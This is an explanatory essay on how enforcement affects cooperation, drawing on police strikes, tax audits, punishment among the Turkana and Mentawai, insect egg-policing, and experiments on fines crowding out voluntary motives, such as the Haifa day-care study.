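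According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, the disorder lasted about 16 hours. One police officer died, about 30 people were injured, and damage came to about 2 million dollars. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker counts six bank robberies, a hundred looted shops and 12 fires. A newspaper report from that week, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, mentions two people shot dead and about 800 provincial police sent into the city.

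This was a poor test of the effect of removing only the police. The firefighters were also on strike, the taxi drivers already had a grievance, and the city had been through a long period of bombings and bank robberies. The bank robbers were probably experienced criminals, but with a hundred shops looted, many other people probably joined in. Some may have looted only after seeing others do it, as in Granovetter's model of a riot.

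Other police strikes had very different results. In 1983 the sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl examined strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent rise in reported crime. But supervisors and other forces often filled in, and victims may have reported fewer crimes. In 2017, more than 100 people were killed in about the first week of a police strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Trolle thought armed gangs did not take over Copenhagen partly because it had been a peaceful city with little organised crime.

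Smaller changes in police numbers are easier to study. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018, and estimates that each additional 10 to 17 officers prevented about one homicide a year. Larger forces also made fewer arrests for serious crimes, so they seem to have prevented crimes and not merely locked up more offenders. Piza and Chillar (2021) compared Newark, New Jersey, which laid off 13 per cent of its officers, with neighbouring Jersey City, which avoided layoffs. Crime then rose in Newark relative to Jersey City.

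The kind of policing also matters. In late 2014 and early 2015, New York's police sharply reduced their enforcement of minor offences while still responding to serious ones. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) found that complaints of major crimes fell by 3 to 6 per cent. People may have been less likely to report crimes during the slowdown, but the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of policing prevents crime.

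### Income that nobody else reports

Tax records can show how the same people behave with and without close monitoring. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income to the tax authority, but people report some income themselves, such as earnings from their own business. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority chose at random for a thorough audit.

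The auditors found an evasion rate of about 0.3 per cent on income that third parties had reported and around 40 per cent on self-reported income. The overall rate was low because third parties report most income.

The incentives differ greatly. Suppose that hiding some income saves 100 kroner in tax, and that anyone caught has to pay the tax and a fine of another 100. If the chance of being caught is *p*, hiding the income gains

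$$100(1-p) - 100p = 100 - 200p$$

kroner on average, so it pays if *p* is below a half. With a 5 per cent chance, the average gain is 90 kroner. If an employer has already reported the income, a computer will almost certainly notice the difference, and the person can expect to lose nearly 100.

Having self-reported income predicted tax evasion much better than age, sex, marital status or church membership did. If a fixed minority of dishonest people caused most evasion, personal characteristics might be expected to predict it. Dishonest people may choose to work for themselves because it is easier to cheat, so the difference between employees and the self-employed doesn't by itself show that opportunity leads people to evade. But people who hid their own business income generally declared their wages in full, so their honesty about wages would have been a poor guide to what they did when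 nobody could check.

Many people in the experiment declared income that the authority had little chance of discovering, so the results don't show that everyone would cheat. But the auditors probably missed some hidden income, so it's hard to say how many of these people were honest.

Kleven and colleagues also found that people declared more self-reported income the year after an audit. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of it too, and had a larger effect when the stated probability of an audit was higher.

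Later trials showed a similar pattern. In Chile, Pomeranz (2015) ran experiments covering more than 400,000 firms. Letters announcing closer monitoring had less effect on sales between firms, where the buyer's records already helped the tax authority check the seller's, than on sales to consumers. In Belgium, De Neve and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments on income taxpayers. Simpler letters increased compliance, and warnings about penalties increased it further, but appeals to civic duty did not work.

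Antinyan and Asatryan's meta-analysis, *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, combined about 1,000 estimates from more than 40 trials. Warnings raised the probability of compliance by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than moral appeals, which had little effect on average. These results modestly favour the incentive account. A moral appeal may fail because the people it could persuade were already paying.

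### Punishment without a state

Tax offices and police forces are recent inventions, so some researchers look to societies without them for evidence of how people enforced cooperation in the past. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central political authority. Turkana warriors raid other groups for cattle in parties of several hundred men, most of whom are neither close relatives nor everyday companions. Each man could gain by turning back before the fighting and leaving the risk to the others.

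Mathew and Boyd gathered accounts of 88 raids. Some warriors deserted or held back, and their communities often punished them. Men of the offender's own age group might tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him slaughter one of his animals. They discussed the case first, which made a punisher less likely to face the offender's anger alone.

This is good evidence that a society can organise punishment without police, even when punishing burdens those who do it. It doesn't show how many men would have gone on raids without punishment, because Mathew and Boyd did not compare communities with and without it. Warriors could also win cattle and a good reputation. Baumard and Liénard objected that a deserter endangers the men who stay, so those who punish him may be victims defending their own interests.

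In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (2022), Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 cases of wrongdoing among the Mentawai, who grow crops and keep pigs on islands off Sumatra. They found no evidence that uninvolved people directly punished offenders. The victim or the victim's family demanded compensation, often in pigs or other property, and a third party might help the two sides agree.

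The mediators' main task seems to have been to keep a quarrel from growing and let both sides deal with each other again. Making offenders pay compensation can also deter people from offending. This system lacks the part of strong reciprocity in which people with no stake in a dispute punish the offender at a loss to themselves.

The two studies' findings may differ partly because they concern different kinds of offence. The owner of a stolen pig has a reason to demand payment, but desertion harms a whole raiding party, so no single person is left to make the claim. Mentawai people who fail to share meat also harm a wider group, and many Mentawai believe that a water spirit attacks those who don't share. Neither study shows what all societies did before states existed, but together they make it unlikely that one form of punishment was universal.

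### Why most worker bees lay no eggs

Some insects police each other without institutions. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Few do, and other workers eat most of those eggs. In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks explained this with relatedness, a measure of how likely two animals are to share genes through common ancestors.

A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 and to her brother, a son of the queen, 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If she has mated with *n* males who each fathered an equal share of the workers, it is on average

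$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}.$$

| Males the queen has mated with | Relatedness to a brother | Average relatedness to another worker's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. Each worker then does best by laying eggs herself and stopping other workers from laying, which makes egg-laying a kind of collective action problem. Workers also police each other's egg-laying in some species whose queens mate only once. Relatedness isn't the only possible reason for policing, because too many egg-layers can leave a colony short of labour.

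In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees and nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where the queen or other workers destroyed a larger share of workers' eggs. Workers were also less likely to lay where they were less closely related to each other, the opposite of what one would expect if they held back only to help their relatives.

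In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing largely stops, more workers laid eggs, but fewer did so in species whose workers were closely related. Policing therefore explains most of the restraint in a normal colony, and relatedness explains some of the restraint that remains without policing. However, a queenless colony usually has little future, so workers also lose less if they stop working for it.

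### Restraint and policing in one model

The biologist Steven Frank combined relatedness and policing in a model published in 1995. Members of a group compete for a shared resource, and the harder they compete, the less there is to share. Let $z_i$, between 0 and 1, be how hard member *i* competes and $a_i$ how much that member spends on policing. The group averages are $\bar z$ and $\bar a$, and each unit of policing costs *c*. The member's reproductive success is

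$$w_i = \left(\bar a - c a_i + (1-\bar a)\frac{z_i}{\bar z}\right)\bigl(1-(1-\bar a)\bar z\bigr).$$

The first bracket is the member's share minus what it contributes to policing, and the second is the total the group can divide. With policing, members divide a fraction $\bar a$ equally and compete only for the rest.

Without policing, competition settles at 1 − *r*, where *r* is relatedness within the group, and each member ends up with *r*. Policing can spread when rare if *r* is between 0 and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of policing. The table uses *c* = 0.1.

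| Relatedness | Success without policing | Fraction that policing protects | Success with policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | None | 0.95 |

Very close relatives restrain themselves, so the benefits of policing don't justify the effort. Policing also doesn't evolve among unrelated individuals, because they gain too little from helping the group. Between these extremes, a little relatedness lets policing start, and policing then produces far more cooperation than relatedness could by itself.

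Policing also removes the advantage of self-restraint. With a relatedness of 0.05, members evolve to compete as hard as they can for whatever policing leaves unprotected. If policing then stopped suddenly, they would have nothing to share, while a group that had never had policing would still have a little. Copenhagen's drivers didn't behave like this. People can follow a rule out of habit or because others expect it, and police enforcement need not remove that willingness.

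### Powerful monkeys and selfish punishers

Jessica Flack and colleagues (2006) studied the sudden loss of policing in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. A few powerful males often broke up fights without taking sides. The researchers repeatedly removed three of them for part of a day and watched the rest of the group. With these males gone, conflict increased, and the monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners. They also formed subgroups that were more separate from each other.

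The change was larger than the researchers expected from simply deleting three animals from the network. But the males were dominant, so their absence could have unsettled the group in other ways, such as by letting lower-ranking animals compete for status. The monkeys also had not agreed to any rule. The males could stop fights at little risk because few others would challenge them.

A punisher doesn't have to be cooperative. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* describes a model by Omar Tonsi Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson in which cheats punish other cheats to keep victims for themselves. In the four-player game, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens, but only 36 if a second player also free rides. The first would gain 8 tokens a round by making the second contribute, so it could recover a punishment cost of 5 tokens in one round.

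The three contributors would then earn 24 tokens each. Without the free-riding punisher, they would earn more if everyone still contributed, but only 20 if nobody did. The biologist Peter Richerson compares being allowed to cheat to being paid for policing. *Scientific American* gives the example of tree wasps, among which some workers lay eggs but sting others that try to do the same. In the experiment by Weber, Weisel and Gächter, free riders punished about as much as conditional cooperators did. The free riders may have had a similar motive, though they could not gain from punishing in a single round.

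Nothing in the model stops these punishers from taking more and more. Richerson mentions gangs that begin by enforcing agreements and end up running protection rackets. Wilson accepts that selfish punishment may produce a poor mix of cheats and cooperators, and thinks competition between groups has to correct this. In the simulations, selfish punishers also became rarer when punishers lost little by punishing, because many others were then willing to punish.

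Human neighbours are usually no more related than strangers, so the relatedness that explains egg-eating in bees can't explain why people report a burglar or pay for a watchman. In Steven Frank's model, policing never starts when relatedness is zero. People can start it in other ways, such as by agreeing on a rule, paying someone to enforce it or building a reputation for fairness. They can also change their behaviour as soon as they learn the police have gone, whereas the bees and wasps in these models change over generations.

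## When does enforcement weaken cooperation?

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume accepted the maxim that people designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. He found it strange that this could be good advice in politics but "false in fact", since most people are more honest than that in private life. He argued that honour restrains people who act alone, but a politician who harms the public for his party's sake can count on the party's approval. He added that an assembly decides by majority vote, so it acts selfishly whenever most of its members do.

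*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) argues that rules written for selfish citizens may weaken the moral motives of everyone else. Economists call this loss of voluntary cooperation crowding out. Such rules could leave a group with more selfish members, even though they seem safe because honest people lose nothing from penalties they never incur.

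### How a fine can reduce contributions

In the four-player game, each token contributed loses the contributor 0.6 tokens. Suppose a player's conscience makes each contributed token worth an extra *v*, and the group introduces a fine of *s* for each token withheld. In a model by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, an incentive can reduce *v* in two ways. Its mere presence removes a share *c*, and each unit of the fine removes a further share *d*. With the fine, the player's total motive to contribute is

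$$M = s + v(1 - c - ds),$$

compared with *v* before. The fine therefore weakens the motive to contribute if

$$v(c + ds) > s.$$

In the table, the willing player has a *v* of 0.7 and the selfish player has a *v* of 0. The table assumes that any fine, whatever its size, halves the willing player's voluntary motive. A player contributes if the total motive is above 0.6.

| Fine per token withheld | Willing player's motive | Selfish player's motive | Who contributes? |
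|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 | The willing player |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Nobody |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | The willing player |
| 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 | Both |

The small fine makes the willing player stop cooperating and doesn't get the selfish one to start. It also reduces cooperation more among people with a stronger conscience, so a badly chosen fine does most harm where people cooperated well without it. But this isn't always a reason to use smaller fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the problem to that of a doctor who may raise the dose after finding that a drug is weaker than expected.

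An incentive can crowd out voluntary motives and still raise contributions. Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) tested this with 192 German students, some of whom could win a bonus for contributing the most in their group. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compared the students' contributions with what selfish players would have contributed.

| Bonus | Selfish players would give | Students gave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
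| None | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| 12 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| 60 | 50 | 53 | 3 |

The large bonus raised the students' contributions by 16 units, but selfish players would have raised theirs by 25. Most of the students' voluntary giving had disappeared, and anyone who checked only whether the bonus raised contributions would have missed this.

### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known case of a fine that backfired is in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. Four weeks into the study, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (then about 2.70 dollars) per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

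| Average late collections per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centers began fining parents 10 shekels for late pickups, lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was little to pay for extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

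By contrast, Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. The town had involved parents in planning the fines and explained how lateness affected the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the centre could exclude the child.

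There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall in lateness. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at roughly 0.6 per cent of collections compared with about 5 per cent in Haifa. Because the town changed several things at once, it is unclear which ones mattered. Still, the two cases together make it unlikely that fining parents always backfires.

### A price, an insult or a bad example?

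Gneezy and Rustichini's title, "A Fine Is a Price", gives one explanation of the Haifa result. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without guilt. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume a norm that anything once sold remains a commodity.

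They also suggest that the fine may have reduced parents' fear rather than their goodwill. The original contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often. Parents would have learned from the fine that the owner was unlikely to do anything worse, and they would still have believed this after the fine ended. Exclusion remained possible in Asnières, which may be why parents there did not draw the same conclusion.

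People may also take a fine as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld (2004), in *Distrust*, tested this by giving one person, the agent, 120 units to share with another, the principal. Each unit the agent gave up was worth two to the principal. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum amount, but most did not. Agents who faced a minimum tended to give less than those whose principals trusted them to choose the amount.

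A required minimum can raise or lower the average contribution, depending on the mix of agents and how willing givers respond. Suppose half would give nothing voluntarily and half would give 40 units, for an average of 20. With a minimum of 10, the selfish half gives 10. If the others resent the requirement and give only 25, the average falls to 17.5. If they give 35, it rises to 22.5.

Later experiments were closer to the second case. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, describe their first attempt to repeat the result as unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, in *Hidden costs of control* (2012; reissued online in 2025), then ran four more repetitions, which largely confirmed that control has a hidden cost, but one usually too small to outweigh its benefit.

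Resentment also seems to depend on what the person in control wants. In a German experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Investors could threaten to fine trustees who returned less than requested. The threat sharply reduced what trustees returned when the investor demanded most of the gains, but made no significant difference when the demand left the trustee at least half. But selfish trustees would rather pay a fine than meet a large demand, so resentment may not explain the whole difference.

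A new penalty can also reveal that other people are breaking the rule. The notice in Haifa began with the statement that "some parents have been coming late". A conditional cooperator might have worried less about being late because of this, and would then have seen the number of late parents rise each week. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that one more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who already has to stay for another. Lateness could also have remained high after the fine ended because everyone still expected others to be late.

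These explanations suggest different remedies. If parents treat the fine as a price, the centre can raise it or make clear that paying it does not make lateness acceptable. If they resent the fine, the centre needs to show that it is fair. If they have learned that others are late, the centre has to change how punctual they expect other parents to be, for example by telling them that most come on time.

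### How common is crowding out?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments with over 26,000 people in 36 countries. They found crowding out more often than the opposite, crowding in, which appeared in 31 per cent of the experiments. These figures don't show how common crowding out is in everyday life, because researchers chose games in which people had voluntary motives to lose. Hotel cleaners offered an incentive to work faster, for example, may have no such motives.

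Some of the damage may last after a scheme ends. In Falkinger's tax experiments, students who had played under the scheme gave 26 per cent less once it ended than students who had never played under it. They may have lost some willingness to give voluntarily, but they may also have learned from the scheme to look for the choice that paid best.

Other penalties seem to have strengthened voluntary motives. In 2002 Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a large publicity campaign, and bag use fell by 94 per cent within two weeks. In Switzerland, turnout fell after the authorities abolished a tiny fine for not voting. Making voting easier by allowing postal ballots had no effect on turnout. The fine probably mattered more as a reminder of civic duty than as a cost.

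In an experiment by Cárdenas (2004), Colombian villagers took an average of 44 per cent less from a shared resource than selfish players would have taken. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Increasing the fine made almost no further difference. The experimenters had also announced the best level of use for the group, so the fine may have worked by drawing attention to a norm.

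Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, draws on work by Frey and Jegen to argue that outside intervention weakens voluntary motives if people feel controlled by it, and strengthens them if people feel it supports what they already wanted to do. This explanation fits many of the results, but it is hard to use for prediction unless someone finds out beforehand how people will see the rule.

### Paying people to punish

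Rewards for catching offenders give a selfish inspector in the inspection game a reason to look, but they may also make people doubt why the inspector is punishing them. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this with 950 Americans, who each received 20 dollars and could either keep it all or split it equally with another person. Some made this choice with no punisher present. Others knew that a third person could take 5 or 10 dollars from them whatever they chose, and some of these also knew that the punisher would earn a bonus for doing so.

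About 58 per cent of people shared the money when there was no punisher, about 59 per cent when there was an unpaid punisher, and about 49 per cent when the punisher was paid. People shared less with a paid punisher even before anybody had punished them, so they were reacting to what they expected. The size of the penalty made no clear difference.

In a 12-round version with 668 people, punishers earned 5 cents each time they took money from someone. When paid, they punished selfish people more often, but they also punished more of the people who had shared.

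| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Punished people who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished people who shared | 8% | 23% |

At these rates, with a 10-dollar penalty, a person would gain 5.70 dollars more on average by keeping the money than by sharing it if the punisher was unpaid, and 5.10 dollars more if the punisher was paid. Paying the punisher therefore made selfishness slightly less profitable, yet sharing fell. According to the incentive account, sharing should have risen, at least among people who guessed these rates correctly.

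People may have expected paid punishers to be much less fair than they were. To test this, Alam and Rai had 994 people play eight rounds against what they believed were human punishers. The punisher was actually a program that punished everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared. Sharing rose over time, but it stayed lower among people who thought the punisher was paid. In another experiment, with 1,011 people, some punishers could take money only from those who had kept everything. This removed the difference between paid and unpaid punishers.

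Fear of unfair punishment therefore seems to explain much of the effect. Paying the punisher may also change what people think the game is about. Among other participants who imagined playing, 72 per cent of those told about a paid punisher thought the aim was to earn as much as possible, compared with 53 per cent of those told about an unpaid one.

The people who stood to gain from sharing did not foresee this. When 399 of them could choose, 42.5 per cent picked a paid punisher, 24.5 per cent an unpaid one and 33 per cent none. The most popular kind of paid punisher, who could take 10 dollars, reduced their expected earnings by almost 20 per cent compared with having no punisher.

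Alam and Rai suggest that bonuses for arrests or tickets could reduce cooperation with the police in the same way. This is plausible, but players in the game had unusually good reasons to be suspicious, because they did not know how large the bonus was and could not appeal. In Törbel, where the official kept half of each fine, anyone could count a neighbour's cows, so the official would have found it hard to fine an innocent villager. Rewards for catching offenders are probably safest where innocent people are hard to punish.

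### Enforcers who take bribes

An enforcer may also profit by accepting bribes not to punish. In the four-player game, a free rider among three contributors earns 44 tokens. If the police would otherwise take 13 of them, both the free rider and the police gain from a bribe of 6. The free rider keeps 38 tokens, more than the 32 earned by contributing. Greater power to punish can make this worse, because an official who can take 30 tokens from anyone can demand a large bribe from contributors too.

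In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) used a public goods game in which players could bribe the leader who had the power to punish them. The possibility of bribery reduced contributions by about 25 per cent. Giving leaders more power usually raises contributions in such games, but it lowered them when bribery was possible.

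The researchers then tried two remedies, making the leaders' behaviour public and giving leaders a stake in the public good. Both helped under some conditions, but they reduced contributions further when leaders had little power and contributions brought a low return. One possible reason is that publicity shows people how common bribery is, which makes it seem normal. Exposing corruption may therefore help only if the group can also do something about it.

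### Who guards the guardians?

A group could hire an inspector to watch its police, but then somebody has to watch the inspector. If everyone in this chain is selfish, the last person has no reason to act, so the one before has nothing to fear, and so on down to the police. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz answered that the chain can end with people who enforce the rules because they think it is right. Selfish officials below them then have a reason to do their jobs, if their superiors can find out what they do.

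A society with enforcement needs far fewer honest people than one without it, but its rules still depend on some of them. This limits Hume's maxim that rules should treat everyone as a knave. Hume faced the same difficulty with the House of Commons, which controlled taxation and could have taken as much power as it wanted. He thought it held back because many members wanted the offices that the Crown could give them, but he added that the Crown also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

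Another solution is for the public to police officials, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where people stop cooperating if officials neglect their work. Serra (2008) tested audits and citizen reporting in a bribery game with 180 British students. Audits alone did not reduce the number of officials who demanded bribes, and those who did demanded larger ones, perhaps to make up for the risk. Fewer officials demanded bribes when citizens could also report them. Citizen reporting doesn't require an incorruptible person at the top, though someone must still act on the reports.

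### When does enforcement support voluntary cooperation?

Penalties seem to work better when people have chosen them. In a Swiss experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006), mild penalties for free riding had no significant effect on compliance when the experimenters imposed them, but compliance was much higher when the players had voted for them. Players may have learned from the vote that others disapproved of free riding. Ugandan farmers likewise contributed more under monitors they had elected. People who vote for penalties may also be more cooperative to begin with, so experiments that let some groups choose can exaggerate the benefit of choice.

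Punishment also works better if the punisher has nothing to gain from it. In the Zurich experiments, free riders gave more after strangers had paid to fine them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the free riders felt ashamed because they took the fines as honest disapproval. Masclet and colleagues (2003) found that students also contributed more when others could give them points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on their earnings. The students who gave too little probably accepted that they deserved the disapproval, whereas people punished for contributing a lot tend to contribute less afterwards.

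Protection from free riders can itself make people more willing to contribute. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) told some students in Japan that other players would be punished for not cooperating. These students cooperated more, even though they could not be punished themselves.

The small fine that failed in Haifa stayed at 10 shekels however late parents were and however often. Ostrom's graduated sanctions also begin with a small penalty, but it rises with each offence and can end in exclusion, so people can't treat the first fine as the price of breaking the rule.

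People may still see a penalty as unfair. Bohnet and colleagues (2010) let investors in a trust game punish partners who betrayed them. With this option, more Saudi but fewer American investors trusted their partners. A rule that works well in one group may therefore discourage cooperation in another, even if it changes everyone's payoffs in the same way.
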